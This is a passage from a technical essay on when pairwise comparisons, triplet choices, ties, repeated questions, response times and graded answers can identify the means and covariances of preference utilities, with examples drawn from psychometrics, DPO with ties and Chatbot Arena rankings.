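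For ε = δ = 0.05, each pair must appear in more than about 300 answers. One triplet ranking covers three pairs, so ten alternatives require at least 4,500 answers and a hundred require about 494,000. These numbers are necessary but not sufficient. They grow with n², which is manageable for a menu or a questionnaire but not for a reward model, where every response to every prompt counts as an alternative.

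Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call their estimator near-optimal because both theorems contain the factor n²ε⁻² and depend on δ in the same way, apart from logarithms. The claim doesn't extend to γ, which doesn't appear in the lower bound. Both populations used to prove that bound consist of almost independent, equally popular alternatives, for which γ is close to its maximum of 1/6. The theorems therefore don't show whether the number of answers needed when some orders are rare is anywhere near proportional to γ⁻²⁴.

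Estimating the means alone requires far fewer answers. For the Bradley-Terry model, Vojnović and Yun cite an earlier result that on the order of n·log n comparisons suffice when all pairs appear equally often on average. Their own bounds depend on how well the comparisons connect the alternatives. The error is large if the alternatives fall into two groups with few comparisons between them. Not every pair has to appear, because the distribution of the random parts is known in these models. An unrestricted covariance matrix, however, has a separate entry for every pair, and answers about other pairs don't determine that entry.

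### A standard error for planning

A simple calculation gives a more realistic idea of how many answers to collect. Take three alternatives with independent utilities, equal means and equal variances. Each is the favourite of a third of the population. If N people choose the best of three, the standard error of an observed share p is

√(p(1 − p)/N),

which is 0.015 for N = 1,000. If the analyst knows that the means are equal, the correlation between two utility differences is the cosine of the angle π(1 − 2p). At the true angle of 60 degrees, a small error in the share produces an error 2π·sin 60° = 5.44 times as large in the correlation. The standard error of the correlation is therefore about 0.08, for a true value of 0.5. With 10,000 answers, it falls to 0.026.

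The analyst usually has to estimate the pair shares too, and then it matters a lot which respondents answer which questions. The table gives the standard errors for the same population.

| Data | Answers in total | Standard error of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-three, means known to be equal | 1,000 | 0.081 |
| Best-of-three, means known to be equal | 10,000 | 0.026 |
| Best-of-three and all three pairs, a different 1,000 people for each | 4,000 | 0.101 |
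| Complete rankings | 1,000 | 0.041 |

A thousand complete rankings and four thousand separate answers identify the same parameters, but the rankings give much more precise estimates because the chance errors in the pair shares and the best-of-three shares partly cancel when the same people supply both.

The difference is much larger in Model B, where the best-of-three share of alternative 1 is only half a percentage point below its upper limit. Suppose the analyst knows the pair shares exactly and collects 1,000 best-of-three answers. In about 37 percent of such samples, the observed share exceeds the limit and the recovery has no solution. The angle at alternative 1 is only 21.8 degrees, and its standard error is about 17 degrees. With 1,000 complete rankings, the standard error is roughly 3 degrees, even if the analyst doesn't know the pair shares beforehand. This figure is approximate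 because it depends on the five or so people in the sample who rank the alternatives 3, 1, 2.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how many rankings a study with many alternatives needs. If the alternatives are independent and equally popular, N complete rankings of a triplet determine the ratio of two of its spreads with a relative standard error of about 1.5/√N, or 4.7 percent for N = 1,000. Ten alternatives with a fixed reference form 36 triplets, so collecting 1,000 rankings of each takes 36,000 rankings. Comparing s_jk with s_12 then requires two triplets, {1, j, k} and {1, 2, j}, which raises the relative standard error to 6.6 percent. Fitting all the triplets together would reduce it somewhat. If some alternatives are unpopular or nearly identical, a pilot study can show which orders are rare, and the analyst can collect more rankings of the triplets where those orders occur.

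## Get the missing information from pairs: linked answers, repeats, ties and response times

The impossibility theorem for pairs applies to anonymous records that contain only the winner. An analyst may also know which answers came from the same person, how often people see no difference, or how long they take to answer. Any of these can help recover the spreads without showing anyone three alternatives at once, but each requires an additional assumption, and some of these are hard to check.

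### Two answers from the same person

Suppose each person compares alternative 1 with 2 and then with 3. If their utilities stay the same between the two answers, people who choose 1 both times like it best of the three. Their share is the best-of-three share of alternative 1, so the recovery procedure for triplets applies without change. Models A and B have the same pair shares, but 63.0 percent of people choose 1 both times in Model A and 68.7 percent in Model B, so linked records distinguish the models.

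Nobody has to answer all three questions. One group can answer the two questions that involve alternative 1, a second the two that involve alternative 2, and a third the two that involve alternative 3. Together, their answers give all three pair shares and all three best-of-three shares. Thurstone already called for linked data in his Case II, but his equations use only the total for each pair, not who gave which answer.

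Linked questions can be informative even if they have no alternative in common. If a person compares i with j and k with l, the covariance between the two utility differences is

Cov(X_i − X_j, X_k − X_l) = (s_il² + s_jk² − s_ik² − s_jl²)/2.

The joint frequency of the two answers therefore depends on the spreads of four pairs that the person didn't compare.

Linked answers help only if people's utilities stay stable between answers. If people draw fresh utilities for every comparison, their answers are independent, and 58.2 percent choose alternative 1 both times in Model A as well as in Model B, so linking the answers adds no information.

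Circular answers are a sign of such instability. With stable utilities everyone has a favourite, so the shares of people who choose 1 twice, 2 twice and 3 twice add up to 100 percent. Any shortfall is the share of people who would answer in a circle if they compared all three pairs. When every pair splits evenly, this share also follows from the angles that the recovery procedure returns:

share of circular answers = (sum of the angles − 180°)/360°.

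With fresh utilities, all correlations between linked answers are zero, each angle is 90 degrees and the formula gives 25 percent, as in the first section. A lack of circular answers is weaker evidence, because people who remember their earlier answers may avoid contradicting them even if their utilities have changed.

### Takane's pair-specific errors

Six alternatives form 15 pairs, so a person who compares them all can give any of 32,768 patterns of answers. Only 720 of these patterns correspond to a ranking. A Thurstonian model with stable utilities gives all the others a probability of zero, so a single person with a circular answer refutes it. In 1987 the psychometrician Yoshio Takane proposed adding an error to each comparison. A person then chooses i over j if

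X_i − X_j + e_ij > 0.

The errors are normal with mean zero, and they are independent of each other and of the utilities. Their variance, ω_ij², can differ from pair to pair.

This model separates the two kinds of randomness described in the first section. The utilities X differ between people but stay fixed for each person, while the errors contain everything that changes from one answer to the next. Σ then describes only the stable differences between people. With both sources of variation, the pair score becomes (μ_i − μ_j)/√(s_ij² + ω_ij²). The errors also weaken the correlation between linked answers, because they add to the variance of each difference but not to the covariance.

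Suppose three alternatives have equal means, and every difference variance and every error variance is 1. Without errors, the correlation between the two differences that involve alternative 1 would be 0.5, and a third of people would choose alternative 1 in both of its pairs. With errors, the correlation is 0.25, 29.0 percent choose alternative 1 in both pairs, and 12.9 percent give answers that form a cycle, such as 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. An analyst who assumes that all pairs have the same error variance can recover the correct parameters from these shares.

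Without that assumption, other parameters fit equally well:

| Pair | Difference variance, equal errors | Error variance, equal errors | Difference variance, unequal errors | Error variance, unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.59 |

Each pattern of answers has the same probability under both versions, but the three alternatives are equally far apart in only one of them. Under joint normality, linked answers to three pairs determine six numbers, which are three pair scores and three correlations. With unequal errors there are seven unknowns, because two mean differences, three difference variances and three error variances make eight, and fixing the scale removes one. The usual n + 2 restrictions, which Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández take from Tsai, are therefore necessary but not sufficient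 here. With four alternatives there are 21 numbers for 14 unknowns, so the count no longer rules out identification.

In their study of six celebrities, Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández first gave each of the 15 pairs its own error variance. Two of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a variance, and they suspected that 96 respondents were too few. They then assumed a common error variance, which removed 14 parameters and hardly worsened the fit. Its estimate was about a quarter of the variance of a single utility. They also simulated 1,000 samples of 96 people from the fitted model, and the nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true values in 92 to 96 percent of the samples. But the fitted model already had a common error variance, so the simulation doesn't show that the celebrities' pairs had one. The error variance also depends on the chosen scale, so only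 its ratio to the difference variances is meaningful.

Allowing error variances to differ between pairs also requires a much larger sample. Maydeu-Olivares simulated studies with seven alternatives, in which each person judged all 21 pairs. With a common error variance, 100 people were enough for accurate estimates. When the analysis allowed each pair its own error variance, even 500 people were too few, and the estimated error variances were on average 6 to 28 percent too high. With 1,000 people, the largest of these biases was still 11 percent. He also traced some of the negative variances in earlier applications to his own previous normalisation, which set the total variance of every comparison to 1. Only one variance has to be fixed, so with seven alternatives this imposed 20 unnecessary restrictions.

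### Asking the same question twice

Asking the same question twice measures the errors directly. If a person's utilities stay the same and each answer has a fresh error, the correlation between the two underlying comparisons is s_ij²/(s_ij² + ω_ij²). In the example with equal errors, two thirds of people give the same answer twice for every pair. In the version with unequal errors, 70.6 percent do so for pairs that include alternative 1, and 61.5 percent for the pair of alternatives 2 and 3. Repeats can therefore distinguish these two explanations, while linked answers to different pairs cannot.

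Repeats alone, however, don't determine the covariance matrix. Dividing the pair score by the square root of this correlation removes the effect of the errors and leaves (μ_i − μ_j)/s_ij for the stable utilities. This is still a ratio, so repeats still can't distinguish Model A from Model B. If people never change their answers, repeating a question adds no information.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study repeats without assuming normal utilities, or any utilities. Each person has a stable type, which determines how likely they are to give each answer to a question. They may also have no strict preference at the moment of answering, for example because they see a tie or find the alternatives impossible to compare. If the format forces them to choose, they pick at random. Saravanan and colleagues then offer three explanations for a question that splits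 50 to 50:

- Everyone has the same tendencies and is equally likely to give either answer.
- Half of people always choose one alternative and the other half always choose the other.
- Nobody has a strict preference, and everyone picks at random because they must.

Anonymous answers look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, code the two answers as +1 and −1. Let μ be the average answer in the population, τ the variance of people's individual average answers, and α the share of responses without a strict preference. Saravanan and colleagues call τ persistent disagreement and prove that anonymous forced choices determine only μ. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

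α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Even when 69.1 percent of people choose one alternative, τ can therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.85.

If the same person answers twice, the covariance of the two answers equals τ, because the answers share only the person's stable tendency and their chance variations are independent. Equivalently, τ is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person's two answers disagree. For example, if two people disagree half the time on a question that splits evenly, but individuals contradict themselves only 20 percent of the time, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. Psychologists use the same principle when they measure a test's reliability by giving it twice.

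Repeats separate the population with two firm camps, where τ is 1, from the other two, where τ is 0. They can't separate a population with evenly balanced tendencies from one without any strict preferences. Giving people the option not to choose does separate these two, because it reveals α directly. Repeats and abstentions together determine all three quantities.

The proof assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's type. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, or if a mood lasts through both questions, disagreement will look more persistent than it is. A longer gap between the questions reduces these effects but gives people more time to change their views. Disagreement may also persist between people with the same values, because each person may interpret the question the same way both times but differently from other people.

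Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data that satisfy its assumptions. They used the estimates to decide whether to treat disagreement on a question as noise, adapt to individual users or ask for more information. With anonymous answers alone, the method performed near chance. With either repeats or abstentions, it still confused two cases with each other, and it reliably chose the correct action only when both were available. These simulations used 512 anonymous answers per question and at most 64 repeated pairs. The method's guarantee requires far more data: about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 anonymous answers for a single question, with a 5 percent risk of error and τ and α at least 0.1 away from the decision thresholds.

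### Ties and a common threshold

Anonymous pairs can also determine the spreads if people may declare a tie. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added ties to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. They reasoned that judges may be unable to perceive small differences and will declare a tie if the difference falls below a threshold, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

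In a Thurstonian model, suppose that everyone declares a tie when their utilities for i and j differ by less than η. Let a be the normal quantile of the share who choose i, and b the normal quantile of the share who choose j. Then

a = (μ_i − μ_j − η)/s_ij

b = (μ_j − μ_i − η)/s_ij.

Adding the two equations removes the means, and subtracting them removes the threshold:

s_ij = −2η/(a + b)

μ_i − μ_j = s_ij·(a − b)/2.

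If η is the same for all pairs, it can serve as the unit of utility. If one pair splits 45 to 45 with 10 percent ties, both quantiles are −0.126, so the spread is 8.0η. If another splits 35 to 35 with 30 percent ties, both are −0.385, so the spread is 2.6η. Without the tie option, both pairs would split 50 to 50.

Ties can also distinguish near-indifference from strong disagreement, which even complete rankings cannot do. Suppose all pairs split evenly and everyone has the same threshold, meaning the smallest difference they notice. The spread is then 8.0 times the threshold if 10 percent of answers on every pair are ties, but only 1.2 times if 60 percent are. The absolute strength of a feeling remains unknown, but it can be compared with the threshold.

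Models A and B also differ in how often people declare ties. With η = 0.1, people in Model A declare a tie between 1 and 2 in 7.0 percent of cases, and equally often between 2 and 3. In Model B, they do so in 5.0 percent of cases for the first pair and 11.7 percent for the second. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because each pair now supplies two numbers instead of one.

This relies on the common threshold. If each pair has its own threshold η_ij, ties determine only the ratio η_ij/s_ij, and the spreads are as uncertain as before. A common threshold has a testable consequence, because the mean differences calculated from the ties must add up. Suppose that Model A is true, but people find 2 and 3 harder to compare and apply a threshold of 0.2 to that pair instead of 0.1. An analyst who assumes 0.1 throughout gets mean differences of 0.5 between 1 and 2, 0.25 between 2 and 3, and 1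 between 1 and 3. Since 0.5 and 0.25 don't add up to 1, the analyst can reject the assumption. With n alternatives, there are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such checks.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that the threshold is common. If Model B is true and each pair's threshold is proportional to its spread, people declare ties exactly as often as in Model A with a common threshold. The mean differences still add up, and the analyst recovers the wrong model. The checks also have no power when all the means are equal, because every mean difference is zero whatever the thresholds are. Comparing the spreads calculated from ties with those from complete rankings or linked answers for a few triplets would give better evidence.

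Judges may also choose a tie for reasons other than closeness. Saravanan and colleagues group ties with refusals, indecision and incomparability because one response option can stand for all of them. For example, two very different essays may produce many ties because judges don't know how to weigh style against accuracy. The formula would then wrongly imply that the essays are similar.

Chen and colleagues used a single threshold for ties in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. They set the threshold so that equally good answers would tie half of the time. Including tied pairs in ordinary training reduced performance in translation and summarisation, but the versions with a tie option avoided this loss. Software selected the tied pairs by their small difference in score, so the result isn't evidence that people share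 a threshold. The model also gives all pairs the same spread, so ties can help estimate only the means.

### Why ties in the chatbot ranking do not identify the spreads

The largest application of a covariance model to pairs with ties seems to contradict the impossibility theorem. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The data contain about 1.37 million comparisons between 129 chatbots, covering 3,455 different pairs. A fifth of the comparisons are ties. Ameli and colleagues state that the covariance matrix is not unique but the variances of the score differences are unique and identifiable.

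Ties don't support this claim. In their extension of the Rao-Kupper model, the probability that chatbot i wins is

P(i wins) = 1/(1 + e^−(z_ij − η_ij)).

The formula used here divides the mean difference by the spread before subtracting the threshold η_ij. A fixed threshold on the utility scale would instead appear as η/s_ij. In the formula used here, the spread affects the probabilities of a win, loss or tie only through z_ij. If the means and spreads change together so that every z_ij stays the same, as from Model A to Model B, all three probabilities stay the same too.

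Ameli and colleagues argue from z_ij rather than from ties. They point out that the likelihood depends on z_ij, which depends on the difference variance, and conclude that the difference variances are observable. This doesn't follow, by the theorem on pairs. Their formal proof shows that all covariance matrices in an equivalence class share the same difference variances, so knowing the class fixes the difference variances. But it doesn't show that the votes determine the class.

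Restricting the covariance matrix may still make the spreads identifiable. Ameli and colleagues give each chatbot its own variance and let up to three common factors account for all the covariances. This requires 516 parameters, whereas an unrestricted model would have 8,256 difference variances. With the 129 means, there are 645 parameters, a few of them redundant, for 3,455 pair scores. Having more pair scores than parameters doesn't guarantee identification. Thurstone's count for Case III was also favourable, yet some values left the dispersions undetermined. A proof would have to show that no two sets of parameters of this restricted form give the same pair scores. The chatbot model is therefore compatible with the theorem, but any identification of the spreads comes from the assumed factors.

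This issue matters less for the groups of similar chatbots that Ameli and colleagues present, because they calculated the groups from the pair scores, which pairs do identify. These scores also include the differences in average quality, which helps explain why the groups largely follow the ranking.

They found that models with a single tie parameter predicted ties with errors of more than 10 percent, and that letting the parameter vary between pairs reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. This shows that η_ij varies on the standardised scale. It doesn't refute a common threshold, because η_ij would also vary if everyone used the same threshold on the utility scale and only the spreads differed. The votes could test whether the threshold is common. With a common threshold and unrestricted spreads, the 3,455 pairs give 6,910 numbers for 3,583 unknowns, which leaves more than 3,000 checks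 on whether the mean differences add up.

### Response times

People usually answer faster when they have a clear preference. The chronometric function describes how the time taken to answer depends on the size of the utility difference. Without further assumptions, choices between two alternatives determine only one point of the distribution of the utility difference, the share that lies below zero. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) show in *Time is Knowledge* that choices and response times together determine the whole distribution if the analyst knows the chronometric function exactly. Someone who chose i within t seconds must have a utility difference above a certain value, so each t gives another point of the distribution.

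For a Thurstonian model, the analyst needs less. Suppose response time depends on the size of the utility difference in the same way for all people and pairs, whichever alternative wins. Let η_t be the difference at which people take t seconds. Those who haven't answered after t seconds have a difference smaller than η_t, like people who declare a tie at that threshold. The tie formula therefore applies, with a and b as the normal quantiles of the shares who have chosen i and j by time t. If 45 percent have chosen each alternative within five seconds for one pair, and 35 percent for another, the spreads are again 8.0 and 2.6 times the threshold. The analyst doesn't need to know η_t and can repeat the calculation with other time limits. If the assumptions hold, every limit gives the same ratios between the spreads, so response times allow more checks than ties do.

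Without an assumption about the shape of the noise, choice shares alone don't determine even which option has the higher mean utility. If 60 percent of people prefer i by one unit and 40 percent prefer j by three, most people choose i although j has the higher mean utility. But if larger differences lead to faster answers, those who choose j answer faster. Under this assumption alone, *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves that the mean utility of i is at least as high as that of j if, at every moment, at least as many people have chosen i as have chosen j.

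If the utility difference is symmetrically distributed around its mean, response times also show which mean differences are larger. Suppose a share p, greater than one half, chooses i over j. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look at the time by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of those who choose i have answered. These fast answers make up 1 − p of all answers, the same share as the choices of j. By symmetry, they come from people whose difference is more than twice the mean, so a person who answers at that time has a difference of twice the mean. A later time therefore means a smaller mean difference.

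In Models A and B, 69.1 percent choose 1 over 2 and 69.1 percent choose 2 over 3, so the relevant response time is about the 45th percentile for both pairs. In Model A both mean differences are 0.5, so the two times are equal. In Model B the differences are 0.7 and 0.3, so the time is shorter for 1 and 2. The times show which difference is larger, but not by how much. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can also predict exact choice shares for pairs that nobody has compared, but only if the noise has the same distribution for every pair. In a Thurstonian model this means equal spreads, which rules out the correlations of interest here.

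Laboratory experiments support the chronometric function, and Benkert and colleagues also cite evidence from eBay sellers, journal editors and an online survey. But they warn that response time depends on more than the strength of a preference. Some people are slower in general, which an analyst can partly correct for by timing them on a baseline question. People may also answer some questions by instinct and others after reflection.

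Response times also depend on how easy the alternatives are to compare. Benkert and colleagues take an example from Amos Tversky, in which people choose between a trip to Paris and the same trip with an extra dollar. The utility difference is tiny, but people answer quickly because one option is obviously better. They take longer to choose between Paris and Rome. A covariance matrix should describe near copies, such as the two Paris trips, as similar, but a fast answer would make them look far apart. Response times are therefore more reliable when all pairs are about equally easy to compare.

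### Graded and numerical answers

Many surveys ask how much better one alternative is. Ulf Böckenholt and W. R. Dillon published a model for such ordered answers to pairs in 1997. Suppose that people can call either alternative slightly or much better, and that everyone says "much better" when the utilities differ by more than η. If a is the normal quantile of the share who find i much better, then

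s_ij = η/(z_ij − a).

For a pair that splits evenly, with 30 percent finding each alternative much better, the spread is 1.9η. If only 10 percent find each much better, it is 0.8η. As with ties, the spreads of different pairs are comparable only if η is the same for all of them.

This format gives three numbers per pair for two unknowns, so each pair also provides a check. The calculation must give the same spread when it uses the share who find j much better instead. If it doesn't, the grades are not symmetric or the utility difference is not normal. The check cannot detect a threshold proportional to the spread, because such a threshold affects both sides equally.

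If people could report the utility difference as a number, the average report would give the mean difference and the variance of the reports would give s_ij². The analyst would not need linked answers or have to assume a normal distribution. But everyone would have to use the numbers in the same way. If some people spread their answers over the whole scale and others stay near the middle, the variance reflects how they use the scale as well as their preferences. Random errors also add to the variance, and the analyst needs repeats to remove that part.

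The table lists what each kind of information adds to anonymous pair shares in a Thurstonian model. Where means and spreads can be recovered, they are known only up to a common scale.

| Data | What they add | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Linked answers to different pairs | Best-of-three shares, and from them the means and spreads | Utilities stay the same between answers |
| Linked answers with Takane's errors | Means and spreads of the stable utilities | Independent normal errors; with three alternatives, also equal error variances or data from repeats |
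| Repeats of the same question | The stable part of the disagreement on each pair, but not the spreads | Stable tendencies and no influence of the first answer on the second |
| Option not to choose | The share of people without a strict preference | People use the option whenever they have no strict preference |
| Ties | Means and spreads in units of the threshold | The same utility threshold for all people and pairs |
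| Response times | Means and spreads, with a check at every time limit | The same decreasing relation between utility difference and time for all people, pairs and answers |
| Graded answers | Means and spreads, with one check per pair | The same boundaries between grades for all people and pairs |
| Numerical differences | Means and spreads without a normal distribution | The same linear use of the scale by everyone, and no random errors |

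## Test the normal-distribution assumption

Triplet choices identify the means and spreads of utilities only because the model assumes that utilities are normally distributed. Complete rankings of four alternatives have 23 independent proportions, which a Thurstonian model describes with eight parameters. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, even complete rankings reveal only how common each order is, and choices can reveal less.

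### When the majority and the mean disagree

Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer A to B by 1 unit and 40 percent prefer B to A by 10 units. The mean utility difference between A and B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

B has the higher mean utility, but the majority chooses A. This cannot happen in a Thurstonian model, because Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/s_AB) is above one half exactly when μ_A is above μ_B. Given that A is chosen 60 percent of the time, the model estimates that A's mean is 0.25 spreads above B's, when it is actually 0.63 spreads below. The model still fits the data perfectly, as it always does with a single pair.

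The example assumes that one person's units are comparable with another's, which choices cannot establish. With a common scale, the error comes from asymmetry, because the majority and the mean agree whenever the utility difference is symmetric around its mean. Some other conclusions also require symmetry rather than normality. Evans and colleagues note that their result on variances holds for independent utilities with any symmetric distribution that has a density, provided the utilities differ only in scale. With equal means, the more variable alternative is still more likely to be the best of three, but how much more likely depends on the distribution's shape.

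More data on choices would not correct the error. In Model A, the mean of alternative 1 is 0.5 higher than the mean of alternative 2. If we multiply all the utilities of everyone who prefers 2 to 1 by ten, every choice and ranking stays the same, but the mean of alternative 2 becomes 1.28 higher than the mean of alternative 1. We can therefore use choices to reject the assumption that utilities are normal, but not to confirm it.

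### What choices reveal without a shape

Suppose an analyst knows the choice shares from every set of alternatives and assumes only that each person has a stable order of preference. With three alternatives, these shares determine the probability of each of the six possible orders. With four, there are 24 possible orders and therefore 23 independent probabilities. The six pairs, four triplets and full set provide only 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 independent proportions, which are too few to determine them all.

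*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) presents Peter Fishburn's 1998 counterexample, which consists of two populations with no order in common.

| Population | Order of one half | Order of the other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Second | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |

Everyone in both populations ranks 1 and 2 above 3 and 4. If a set contains both 1 and 2, half of people choose each. If it contains only one of them, everyone chooses that one. If 3 and 4 are the only options, half choose each. The two populations therefore have the same choice shares for every set, even though everyone who prefers 1 to 2 also prefers 3 to 4 in the first population, and none of them do in the second. Asking each person to choose both between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4 would distinguish the populations.

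Choices do determine certain sums of ranking probabilities. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that, for any set and any alternative in it, they fix the share of people who rank that alternative first within the set but below everything outside it. For alternative 3 and the set of 3 and 4, this share is

P(3 over 4) − P(3 best of 1, 3, 4) − P(3 best of 2, 3, 4) + P(3 best of all four).

It combines the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 4 and equals one half in both of Fishburn's populations. With three alternatives, the same calculation gives a single order, which is the identity from the first section.

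Turansick shows that the ambiguity in Fishburn's example is the only kind. The distribution over orders is not unique exactly when two orders in the population have the same set of alternatives at the top but rank both that set and the remaining alternatives differently. Swapping the lower parts of the two orders then leaves every choice share unchanged. A Thurstonian model whose centred covariance matrix has rank n − 1 gives every order a positive probability, so with four or more alternatives, non-normal utility distributions can always produce the same choice shares.

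Assuming normality leaves only one of these explanations. The triplet choices determine all the spreads, and the spreads determine the covariance between X_1 − X_2 and X_3 − X_4. This covariance then determines the share of people who prefer both 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The analyst hasn't observed that share, and the choices would not determine it without normality.

Economists have also restored uniqueness by ruling out some orders, but Chambers and Turansick show in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that the fraction of possible orders an identified model can admit rapidly approaches zero as the number of alternatives grows. Another approach is to let people choose between lotteries. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that these choices determine the distribution of preferences if everyone maximises expected utility.

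That result doesn't extend to every similar model. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), uniqueness still holds if people are averse to disappointment but fails for weighted expected utility. The weighted model has finitely many parameters and is close to expected utility, so neither property guarantees identification.

### Yellott's comparison of noise distributions

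In *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) asked whether choices can distinguish normal noise from noise of another shape. He studied models in which the utility of alternative i is u_i + X_i, where the u_i are fixed and the noise terms X_i are independent draws from one distribution F. He assumed that the difference between two noise terms has a continuous and strictly increasing distribution function over the whole line. Two models are equivalent for a type of experiment if each can reproduce all the choice probabilities that the other can produce, possibly with different values u_i.

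For pairs, two models are equivalent exactly when their noise differences have the same distribution up to a positive factor. Noise distributions with quite different shapes can meet this condition. For example, replacing a skewed noise term X with −X doesn't change the distribution of the difference between two independent draws, so one cannot tell from pairs which way the noise is skewed. But only normal noise can reproduce all the pair predictions of Case V, because a sum of two independent variables is normal only if both variables are, as Harald Cramér proved in 1936.

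In practice the predictions are hard to tell apart. If two thirds of people choose 1 over 2 and two thirds choose 2 over 3, then 80.6 percent choose 1 over 3 under normal noise, 80.0 percent under Gumbel noise and 77.8 percent under exponential noise. Even if we knew the first two shares exactly, we would need about 20,000 judgments between 1 and 3 for the gap between 80.6 and 80.0 to reach two standard errors. Yellott mentions that Richard Dawkins published a large body of pair data in 1969, and that models with each of these three noise distributions fit it very well.

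Triplets show the differences more clearly. The Gumbel column in the table is a logit model with weights e^u of 4, 2 and 1 for the three alternatives. The last column uses the same values u with the noise reversed. All figures are percentages.

| | Gumbel noise | Normal noise | Reversed Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 over 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1 over 3 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
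| 1 best of three | 57.1 | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| 2 best of three | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| 3 best of three | 14.3 | 12.1 | 10.5 |

Gumbel noise has a long upper tail, so an unpopular alternative sometimes gets a utility high enough to beat both others. Reversed Gumbel noise has a long lower tail, so an extreme draw more often prevents an alternative from being chosen than puts it first.

Yellott's proof uses the characteristic function f(t), the average of e^(itX), which describes a distribution by the amplitudes and phases of waves. The difference between two noise terms has the characteristic function f(t)·f(−t), which equals the squared amplitude and contains no phase. A triplet involves two differences at once, X_2 − X_1 and X_3 − X_1. Their joint characteristic function is

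f(s)·f(t)·f(−s − t),

and this expression depends on the phases as well.

By Yellott's theorem, if the characteristic function of F or G is never zero, the two models are equivalent for the pairs and triplet formed from three alternatives only if F and G have the same shape, meaning F(x) = G(ax + b) for some positive a and some b. The condition holds for the normal, Gumbel and gamma distributions, among others. It follows that only Gumbel noise gives the logit model for three alternatives. If the two models are equivalent for sets of every size, F and G have the same shape even without the condition.

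Yellott conjectured that three alternatives would always suffice, but this turned out to be false. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, gives pairs of distributions whose characteristic functions are zero over whole intervals. For any chosen n, with sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx), the noise densities

sinc²(x)·(1 + cos 2πnx) and sinc²(x)·(1 + sin 2πnx)

produce equivalent models for up to n alternatives but not for n + 1. These densities oscillate rapidly, and nobody would choose them as a description of taste.

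The 1980 paper also proves that two such models are equivalent for rankings of n alternatives exactly when they are equivalent for choices. This holds even if the noise terms depend on each other, as long as their joint distribution is fixed. The proof uses a result of David Strauss from 1979. If f_n and g_n are the joint characteristic functions of the two sets of noise terms, the models are equivalent for choices exactly when, for some positive a,

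g_n(t_1, …, t_n) = f_n(at_1, …, at_n) whenever t_1 + … + t_n = 0.

In other words, the noise differences must have the same joint distribution up to scale, and this also fixes the rankings.

This is consistent with Fishburn's example, where two populations make identical choices but have different rankings, because Yellott compares everything that two models can produce as the values u_i vary, whereas Fishburn compares two populations with fixed alternatives. Varying the u_i reveals the whole distribution of the noise differences, but a single population supplies only one set of values. If all the u_i are equal, for example, independent noise of any shape makes every order equally likely, so no choices or rankings can distinguish normal from Gumbel noise.

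### Populations made up of groups

Thurstone thought it unsafe to assume normality for split populations, which a mixture model can describe. Each person belongs to one of a few groups, and each group has its own logit model. The groups might be, for instance, chatbot users who judge answers by different standards. The Plackett-Luce model extends logit to rankings by assuming that people pick the best alternative, then the best of the rest, and so on.

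*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairs are generically enough to identify two Bradley-Terry groups if there are at least five alternatives. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so randomly drawn parameters would almost surely not be among them. Five alternatives give ten pair shares for nine unknowns (four relative utilities in each group and the size of the first group). Each further alternative adds only two unknowns, whereas in an unrestricted Thurstonian model it adds a spread for every new pair.

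The exceptions can still matter. Suppose that two groups of equal size have exactly opposite tastes, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 in the first group and 1, 2 and 4 in the second. Every pair splits 50 to 50, as it would with weights of 16, 4 and 1 in the first group and 1, 4 and 16 in the second. Pairwise choices therefore don't show how strongly the groups disagree, however many alternatives there are. Best-of-three choices do, because the shares are 35.7, 28.6 and 35.7 percent with the first set of weights and 40.5, 19.0 and 40.5 percent with the second.

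Flavio Chierichetti and colleagues proved in 2018 that choices from pairs and triplets always identify two logit groups of equal size, as Tang (2020) reports in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*. If the groups have different sizes, three alternatives can be too few even when the sizes are known, but Tang proves that this happens only for a negligible set of parameters. Based on numerical experiments, Tang conjectures that four alternatives always suffice.

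*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) settles the question for complete rankings by two groups. The table lists the results for two groups, whose labels are always interchangeable.

| Data | Alternatives needed | Exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous pairs | 5 | Negligible set | Zhang and colleagues |
| Best-of-three choices only | 4 | Negligible set | Zhang and colleagues |
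| Pairs and best-of-three choices, groups of equal size | 3 | None | Chierichetti and colleagues |
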